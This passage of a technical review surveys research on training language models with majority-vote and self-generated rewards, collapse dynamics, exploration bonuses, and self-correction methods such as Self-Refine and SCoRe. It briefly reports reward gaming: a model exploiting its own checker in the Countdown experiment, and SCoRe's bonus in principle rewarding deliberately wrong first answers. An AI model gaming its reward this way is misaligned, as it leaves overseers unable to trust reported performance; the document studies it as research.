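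After training, accuracy fell on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems for Llama-3.2-3B but on only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them. The Llama figures are not quite consistent. Lin and colleagues report that the share of correct samples fell by an average of 0.63 on the problems that got worse, which alone would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points. Yet they measured a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%, and almost no new problems became solvable, so the direction of the finding is more credible than its size.

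Lin and colleagues also studied how the correct answers disappeared. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won nearly 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the last third of training. The winning answer changed often in the early stages and then settled, and accuracy fell only afterwards. They measure this with the flip rate, the share of the last $W$ steps at which a question's majority answer changed:

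$$FR_t = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_s \neq \hat{y}_{s-1}\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_s$ is the majority answer at step $s$. If the last ten votes changed the winner four times, the flip rate is 0.4. Computing it requires no correct answers.

TTRL-Guard uses the flip rate in three ways. While the winning answer to a question keeps changing, it reduces the rewards for that question so that no answer takes over too quickly. It also gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least about a quarter of the votes, because that answer may be correct. If a question was once contested but one answer now dominates, it skips some updates on that question to avoid reinforcing an answer that may be wrong.

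This raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks compared with TTRL, from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems on which Llama got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

TTRL-Guard still depends only on the model's own answers, so it can detect that the model has settled on an answer but not whether that answer is correct. If the model has learned the right answer, TTRL-Guard would then skip useful updates. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when the model starts at roughly 30–70% accuracy, and that its settings may need adjusting for each data set. Without correct answers, it is hard to check the model's starting accuracy or whether the settings suit the data.

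### Safeguards with outside evidence

A small set of problems with known answers can prevent the worst failures. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the checkpoint they chose was close to the best on all of them. This method can detect a collapse that would look like success if measured by the intrinsic reward, but it doesn't correct wrong pseudo-labels.

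When tools can check an answer, they can also correct the labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tool checks to stop a popular false answer from becoming the label. A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, explains more generally that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it is to correlated errors and to exploitation by the model.

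## Why wrong majority answers sometimes help and sometimes ruin training

Training on majority votes made some models more accurate and left others giving the same answer to every question. Vote accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, since models have improved even when most of their votes were wrong. Researchers proposed several explanations in 2026, which differ mainly in whether they treat each problem separately or consider the combined effect of many problems on the same parameters.

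### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, treat each problem separately. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They start from a standard objective, which is to maximise the reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current model $\pi$. If the reward stays fixed, the best new model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

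where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Because the majority reward is either 1 or 0, the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If its probability was $p$, it becomes

$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 3 and the majority answer starts at 40%, three full updates raise it to 67%, 86% and 95%, whether or not the answer is correct.

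The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance from $p$ to $p^*$. Under these assumptions, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1:

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} p^{(k)} = 1$$

The remaining gap, $1 - p^{(k)}$, shrinks geometrically. If every update reaches the optimum, each one eventually multiplies the gap by about $e^{-1/\beta}$, or a third in the example. Real updates stop short of the optimum, so convergence is slower. In the limit, the model gives only the answer that won the first vote.

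He et al. tested the assumption that the majority answer stays the same during training by training on four MATH-500 problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. On each problem, the majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from 7–15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The assumption is less safe with fewer samples and many problems, since Lin et al. saw majority answers change often early in TTRL.

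Most other intrinsic rewards also make a model more certain of what it already favours, but they can distort its responses too. Rewarding a response's total probability favours short responses, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy favours repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest of the five methods to degrade.

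### Rise and fall

In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. With majority rewards, accuracy on AIME and AMC at first matched or exceeded accuracy with gold rewards, then fell while the majority reward kept rising. Changing the sampling temperature, the batch settings or the KL penalty changed when training failed, but nearly every setting eventually did. Drawing more samples, which makes a vote more reliable, led to earlier collapse, within 220 steps with 16 samples per problem and within 180 with 32. Runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

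The theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. If the model settled on its first majority answer to each problem, its accuracy would level off at that of the first vote, which is usually higher than that of a single sample. Accuracy would not drop below its starting point, and the model would keep giving different answers to different problems. The fall must involve training on one problem changing the model's answers to others, which the theorem leaves out.

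Models differ greatly in how long they can train on majority rewards before collapsing, and He et al. use this to predict which ones are worth training with gold rewards. The Model Collapse Step is the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority rewards match the gold rewards. He et al. tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with settings chosen to speed up collapse. Three models collapsed within 22 steps, and the other four after 112 to 195. Models that collapsed later generally gained more from gold rewards. The collapse runs used less than a fifth of the tokens that gold training did.

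He et al. say this test needs no ground truth, but their definition compares majority-vote rewards with ground-truth rewards. Without labels, one would have to detect the collapse another way, such as by waiting until nearly all samples agree.

### Small training sets and wrong votes

The number of training problems also matters. He et al. trained the same model on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the runs with 32 never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

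They then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. At a few early training steps, the majority answer was right on one or two of these problems, but after step 100 it was right on none. The model learned to agree on its wrong answers, yet it became more accurate on AIME 2024 and AMC.

He et al. suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 training problems and about twice that with 512. Local changes could explain why the wrong answers did little harm elsewhere, but they don't explain why accuracy on other problems improved.

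In another experiment, researchers trained a model on one problem at a time, using six problems on which its most confident response was usually wrong. Each time, the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. However, the researchers had picked those two from earlier runs in which the most confident response was usually right, so greater confidence was likely to help. The experiment shows that sharpening can carry over to other problems, but not how often it helps.

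### The push from the rest of the batch

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang argue that a wrong vote has little influence even on its own problem. Training adds up the gradients (the parameter changes computed from each problem) over a batch and applies the total to the whole model. In the three models they measured, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem when batches had at least 64 problems, and for between 3% and 30% when batches had eight.

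For Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems in the first training batch had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the effect of the other problems outweighed that of the wrong label.

They split the majority-vote update into a part that points the same way as the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

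$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - s)\, G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $s$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that is missing. Shrinkage mostly just slows learning. The second part is the misdirection, which they measure by its length relative to the gold update, $R = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{gold}}\|$. In a batch of $B$ problems of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ have wrong votes,

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{\ell_e^2}{\ell_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

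Here $\ell_e$ and $\ell_g$ are the typical lengths of one problem's error and of its gold gradient, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ are the average alignments between different problems' errors and between their gold gradients. An alignment of 0 means the errors have no direction in common.

If $\rho_e = 0$, the misdirection shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong. For example, suppose half the votes are wrong, errors and gold gradients have the same length, and $\rho_g = 0.02$. With $\rho_e = 0$, $R$ is 0.29 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.10 for 2,560. If $\rho_e$ is also 0.02, $R$ is 0.54 for 256 problems and never falls below 0.5, however large the batch.

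### Random errors and shared errors

Random label flips are the simplest case. If the program flips each reward with probability 30%, a correct response receives 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The difference is 0.4 instead of 1. Only the difference matters, because training subtracts the group's mean reward, so the expected update is 40% of the gold update and points in the same direction. In general,

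$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{flipped}}] = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\, G_{\text{gold}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the probability of a flip. At 50% the signal disappears, and above that it reverses. This result is exact if training doesn't also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Wilson and colleagues compared random flips with a rule that, on every problem, marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the estimated cosine between the expected update and the expected gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the update points away from the gold one. Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.

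| Rewards flipped (approximate) | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

They then tested which kind of error majority voting makes. Two gold updates from different sets of problems point in somewhat different directions, so a vote update should be judged by whether it agrees with a gold update as well as a second gold update would. The table makes this comparison for five models before training. Its last column estimates the cosine with the noise from the choice of problems removed.

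| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Vote with gold, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On average, majority votes pushed each model in the same direction as correct labels. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from different problems were about as unrelated to one another as the gradients from a random reward.

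These comparisons leave out problems on which all 16 samples were right or all were wrong, because gold rewards produce no update on them. Majority votes often do produce an update on these problems, for instance by favouring one wrong answer over others. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the noise-corrected cosine stayed near 1, but the misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The vote is therefore a noisier substitute for gold rewards than it appears in the table, especially on data with many problems the model can't solve.

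This account also suggests why He and colleagues' 32 wrong votes could help. On problems with a wrong majority, the vote gradients of Qwen3-4B-Base still shared a direction about as strongly as the gold gradients did. Both rewards may favour general habits, such as finishing the reasoning and giving a readable answer. Wilson and colleagues point out that Qwen models can improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the same test on other models would be more informative.

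### How well models tolerate wrong labels

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether noise only slows learning or also changes where it ends. Results from full training runs vary more than the gradient measurements. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

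Rahman and colleagues replaced correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so the errors were closer to those of a majority vote. Replacing up to 30% of the labels made little difference in most settings. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reported measurable losses at 20–30% wrong labels and found no safe level. A small loss can count as robustness in one paper and damage in another, but the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B is a clear exception to the simple theory.

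### How scattered errors could become a shared one

Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only 26 steps, while He and colleagues saw collapse after hundreds. Even in that time, the errors were weakly related and accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. Between steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients.

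Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how a small shared push could grow until every problem gets the same answer. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and the model's preference on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. For example, $v$ could be a general bias towards answering 1. With $N$ training problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training, while every problem contributes to $v$.

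If the problems are still undecided, a chance push in $v$ tilts many votes the same way. Training rewards those votes and increases the push. Once a problem has settled on an answer, it resists the push. With votes of three samples, this happens when the leading answer has a probability of about 79%. More training problems mean that each one settles more slowly, which gives the shared bias more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

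$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random push, $F(a)$ is how fast a problem with initial confidence $a$ sharpens, and $F^*$ is the speed at the point where problems begin to resist. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. If the problems start out settled enough, the simplified model never collapses.

This would explain why He and colleagues' model collapsed with 512 problems but not with 128. Ding tested the mechanism on a small transformer that compared sums of digits. The network never collapsed when its design cancelled out any shared bias, and it collapsed again when Ding restored a strong enough bias. The quantitative predictions were less reliable, as one network that the formula classed as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

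### What exploration can prevent

Another way to stop a model from settling on one answer is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong such a reward must be for a single problem with $n$ possible answers. In their simplest case, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a second term pulls all the answers towards equal probability. The score $z_i$ that determines the probability $p_i$ of answer $i$ changes at the rate

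$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big)$$

The first term strengthens common answers. The second is exploration, and $c$ sets its strength. There are three regimes:

- If $c$ is below $1/n$, the model almost always commits to the answer that was most probable at the start, as in He and colleagues' theorem.
- If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, all answers end up equally probable.
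- Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Suppose $c$ is 0.2 and all the answers except the leading one are equally probable. If the leading answer starts at 20%, it falls to 10%, the same as the others. If it starts at 30%, it rises to about 76%. Less exploration is therefore needed early on, before any answer has a large lead. Too much exploration doesn't help, because a model that gives every answer the same probability is no more likely to choose the right one than any other.

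A more practical form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers. If $N_a$ of $G$ samples give answer $a$, each of them receives an extra $-c \ln(N_a/G)$. When all but one of the samples agree, each sample in the majority earns $1 - c\ln((G-1)/G)$ and the dissenting one earns $c \ln G$. The dissenting sample earns more if

$$c > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

which is 0.51 for eight samples. This holds if the program adds the bonus before dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. With one dissenter in eight, the division roughly triples the gap between the majority and the dissenter, so a bonus added afterwards has to be two to three times as large.

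Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of its samples gave the same answer, and excluded problems that started with a dominant answer or later had too few readable answers. After 200 steps of ordinary training, 66–79% of the remaining problems had collapsed. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2%, while adding the same bonus afterwards left it at 62–77%.

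Preventing collapse barely improved the model's accuracy on a single attempt. With the bonus, 36.5% of single samples were correct, compared with 35.4% before training and 48.1% with ordinary TTRL. But at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% for TTRL. When a separate reward model chose among 32 samples, its choice was correct on 56.9% of problems with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. Anyone with a good way of choosing among answers would therefore have done better not to train on votes.

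Hwang and Hwang also prove that, on a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes how the answers rank by probability. It can keep a correct minority answer available, but that answer can overtake a wrong majority only with information from elsewhere, such as a checker or other problems.

### Sharpening old answers or finding new ones

In all three main accounts, a vote on one isolated problem mainly reinforces the leading answer. When He et al. trained a model on 25 problems separately, using an entropy-based reward, its top answer changed between right and wrong on only three, becoming correct on two and wrong on one.

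The accounts part over what happens when problems share parameters. He and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards can't take a model beyond what it already knows. TTRL's success in beating the original model's majority vote counts against the strictest version of that claim, and an appendix to their own paper shows that drawing more votes doesn't close the gap. Even with 1,024 samples, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote scored 50.8%, over 17 points below single samples from the trained model. (They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained score is the one that Zuo and colleagues reported for AMC.)

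Wilson and colleagues saw a similar effect on problems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base began with a wrong majority answer on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of those majorities were correct, about three times the rate expected from drawing new samples. Only 3 of 68 correct majorities became wrong. Some of these corrections may come from better presentation, because early in training a third of the model's responses contained no machine-readable answer.

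When training corrects a wrong majority answer, the correct answer may already have been among the samples. Across all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single samples by 23.7 points but that of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6, from 74.7% to 77.2%, so most of the benefit was sharpening. Training with gold rewards raised the vote to 84.5%, so two training runs can evidently end in different places even if their gradients agree at each step. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap in a shorter comparison, so the noise that larger batches average out is probably not the main cause.

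These results suggest that majority-vote training can carry useful habits from one problem to another and turn some minority answers into majority ones. There is little evidence that it teaches a model to solve problems it could never solve before, and Lin and colleagues rarely saw this happen.

### Rewards from checking an answer

He and colleagues think rewards based on checking could take training further, because many solutions are easier to check than to find. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target. Finding a solution can take many attempts, but checking one only requires confirming that it uses the right numbers and reaches the target.

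Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles. The model proposed a solution and was then prompted to check it, and its verdict became the reward. This reward was used to update the model's parameters, not to revise the answer as in self-critique at inference time. Both models became more accurate than with an entropy-based reward. The share of rewards that matched whether the solution was actually correct dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered and stayed above 50%, and accuracy continued to rise.

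He and colleagues class this as an external reward, like a compiler or a proof checker. That description fits the arithmetic better than the experiment, where the model being trained gave the verdict. Unlike a compiler, that model can get worse at checking as its parameters change. The results also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80% and worked with either of two checking prompts. The base version learned with only one.

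## Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer

A model's verdict on its own answer can also go back into the prompt, so that the model can write a better one. Researchers call this self-correction. It differs from majority voting because the model sees its earlier answer before it gives the next one. Much of the work on it assumes that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, as Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

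### The loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) runs the loop with one model and three prompts. The first prompt produces a draft. The second produces feedback on the draft, and includes examples of feedback that names a specific fault and a way to fix it. The third contains all the earlier drafts with the feedback on each, and produces a new version. The loop ends when the output satisfies a rule set for the task, or after four rounds. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Its feedback was that this was slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 could be used instead, and the next draft used it.

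The table gives GPT-4's scores in per cent on four of the seven tasks.

| Task and measure | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (share of comparisons won) | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Speeding up code (share of programs improved) | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Writing with up to 30 required concepts (share covered) | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics (share solved) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Performance on mathematics problems barely improved because the model rarely identified its mistakes. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points.

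Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had already used critique and revision to produce training data at Anthropic. They gave prompts designed to provoke harmful replies to a model trained only to be helpful, then asked it to identify what was harmful in each reply and rewrite it. In one example, the model recommended an app to a user who wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, then revised its reply to advise against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, and each round used one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies to about 183,000 such prompts, mixed with ordinary helpful replies. The resulting model was less harmful than the helpful-only one, without having to critique and revise its answers.

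The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from the instruction to remove harmful content, which the original prompt did not contain.

### What earlier gains depended on

In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only the question, its own answer and its own criticism. Other methods add outside information, such as the output of a program or calculator, retrieved documents, or a hint, taken from the ground truth, that the answer was wrong.

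Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much some early successes depended on such a hint. In those experiments, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this rule. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

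| Model and questions | First answer | Up to two revisions, stopping when right | Two revisions, no ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

With the stopping rule, accuracy can't fall, because the model never revises a right answer. Even random guessing would produce large gains. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that crossed out each rejected answer and picked another at random would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds.

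Without the rule, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues also tried three differently worded feedback prompts with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and accuracy fell with all of them.

Huang and colleagues traced another of the early gains to an incomplete first prompt. In the writing task with up to 30 required concepts, the original prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, and the feedback step pointed out which were missing. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Having the model criticise and revise these drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

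Self-correction is also worth using only if it works better than spending the same computation on more samples and taking a majority vote. Huang and colleagues tested this for multi-agent debate, a related method in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses from GPT-3.5 scored 83.0%, while a majority vote of nine scored 88.2% and a vote of three scored 82.5%. They suggest that debate is another way of finding the answer on which the copies agree, and that it is less efficient than majority voting.

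### Repairs against damage

Whether revision helps depends on how many errors it repairs, how many right answers it spoils, and how many of each there were to begin with. If a model's first answers have accuracy $a$, and revision repairs a fraction $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction $s$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

If a model starts at 80% accuracy, correcting 20% of its errors gains 4 percentage points (0.2 × 0.2), and spoiling 5% of its right answers loses 4 points (0.8 × 0.05). Its accuracy stays the same, even though it is four times as likely to correct a given error as to spoil a given right answer. At 95% accuracy, it would have to be 19 times as likely to keep its accuracy the same. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so if it had spoiled 5% of its right answers, its accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected every error.

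Asking a model to correct its own answer can lower its accuracy. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, told Gemini 1.5 Flash that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but made 30% of its right answers wrong.

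### Training a model to revise

Kumar and colleagues then tried to train a model to correct its own answers. They first tried two fine-tuning methods. STaR fine-tuned the model on its own revisions, keeping only those that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT used wrong answers paired with separately generated right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The table compares these methods with SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they developed afterwards. All figures are percentages of all problems.

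| Method | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with unchanged right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning mostly taught the model to keep its first answers. In the fifth row, the second attempt never changed whether an answer was right. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". They also found distribution shift. The training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the fine-tuned model made different ones. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model got better at correcting the mistakes in the training examples and worse at correcting its own.

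Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the second problem but not the first, because the model practises on answers it has just produced but is not pushed to improve them. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a correct second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not widen. A model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer and then repeating it, so the reward does not favour learning to revise.

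SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's, mistakes included, so the model can earn more only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is ideally above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, a repair earns a bonus of 2, spoiling a right answer costs 2, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra.

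Taken literally, this objective gives two right answers a total reward of 2 and a wrong answer followed by a right one 1 + 2 = 3, so the model could gain by learning to get the first answer wrong. There is no sign that this happened, as its first answers were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus. The bonus raised the accuracy of its second answers from 62.6% to 64.4%.

SCoRe's reported gain of 15.6 points is the difference between losing 11.2 points through revision and gaining 4.4. The gain is smaller when compared with a model that Kumar and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to answer once. That model scored 61.8%, so learning to revise added 2.6 points but required generating a second answer. Revision also improved on voting alone when both methods generated 32 solutions per problem. An ordinary vote over 32 solutions gained 7.4 points, while sampling 16,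 revising each once and then voting gained 10.5.

SCoRe trains a model on data the model generated itself, using gold rewards. It shows that a model can learn to correct itself without outside help at test time, but not that a model could learn this from its own judgements alone.

### Newer models and methods

Self-correction has done better in recent tests than in those of 2023, although some of the gains are hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven data sets. Self-Refine raised average accuracy across the tested models from 75.1% to 81.8% on competition mathematics and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA.

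The second gain is suspiciously large. The starting score of 18.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models often failed to give a readable answer. Revision may have fixed the format of the answers rather than the reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports such an effect in small and medium-sized models. It separates changes between two readable answers from changes in whether the program could read an answer, and finds that nearly all of the change in accuracy came from formatting.

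Simple prompting sometimes worked as well as self-correction. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 86.5% to 92.0%, about the same as Self-Refine's 91.7%. In Reflexion, a model writes down what went wrong before trying again. With external tools, it improved accuracy on all six data sets where Tie and colleagues tried it. Without them, accuracy fell on five of the six, by 10 to 19 points.

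Models trained to reason gained little from an added correction step and took much longer. Tie and colleagues attribute the small gain to the checking that such models already do. DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, learned patterns of verification and reflection from an earlier model's long reasoning chains, and extra correction barely changed its score on most data sets. These models now mostly correct themselves while reasoning towards their first answer, rather than in response to a separate prompt.

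Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that whether self-correction helps depends on the task. They asked five models to revise their answers without outside information. In one test, the models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the formula. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after revision on this task and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

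| Model | Logical formulas | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 on formulas, 2.5 on the exam) | 97.0 → 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Revision almost never spoiled a right answer on the formulas, but it often did on the exam, where the gains are a less convincing sign of self-correction. DeepSeek V3.1 spoiled 63% of its right answers on the exam and corrected only 17% of its wrong ones. Its score still rose 6.5 points, to 20%, because it had initially answered 86.5% of the questions wrong. Random answers would also have scored about 20% if the questions had about five options each.

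Within another benchmark, a set of varied reasoning tasks, revision tended to help more on tasks that two language models rated as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting, so their results don't show whether revision was the best use of the extra computation.

### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Yin Li, 2026) reports that the most accurate of three models repaired the smallest share of its own errors, and proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 answered 66% correctly and repaired 27% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku answered 70% correctly and repaired 29%, and DeepSeek-Chat answered 94% correctly and repaired 17%.

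The evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and corrected five of them, so the 95% interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two rates. The explanation also relies on each model's classification of its own mistakes. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its errors as calculation errors, while DeepSeek-Chat classified most of its own as errors in logic or in reading the problem.

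Stav and colleagues' figures don't show the same pattern. Dividing each model's repairs by its initial errors shows that Gemini Pro, the most accurate model, repaired the smallest share on only one of four benchmarks. On the logical formulas, it repaired all of its errors. A strong model has less to gain from revision because it has fewer errors to repair, but whether those errors are also harder to repair seems to depend on the task.

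Yin Li's experiment also shows why a test of error detection needs to include correct answers. GPT-3.5 judged 82% of its wrong solutions to be wrong, and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, but the experiment included no correct solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. *LUCID* (2026) tests a model on grading both sound and unsound reasoning steps. One round of self-correction raised the grader's accuracy by 6.7 points, mostly by reducing the number of sound steps it wrongly flagged from 144 to 76. The corrected grader still caught only 20% of the unsound steps.

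### Acting on correct feedback

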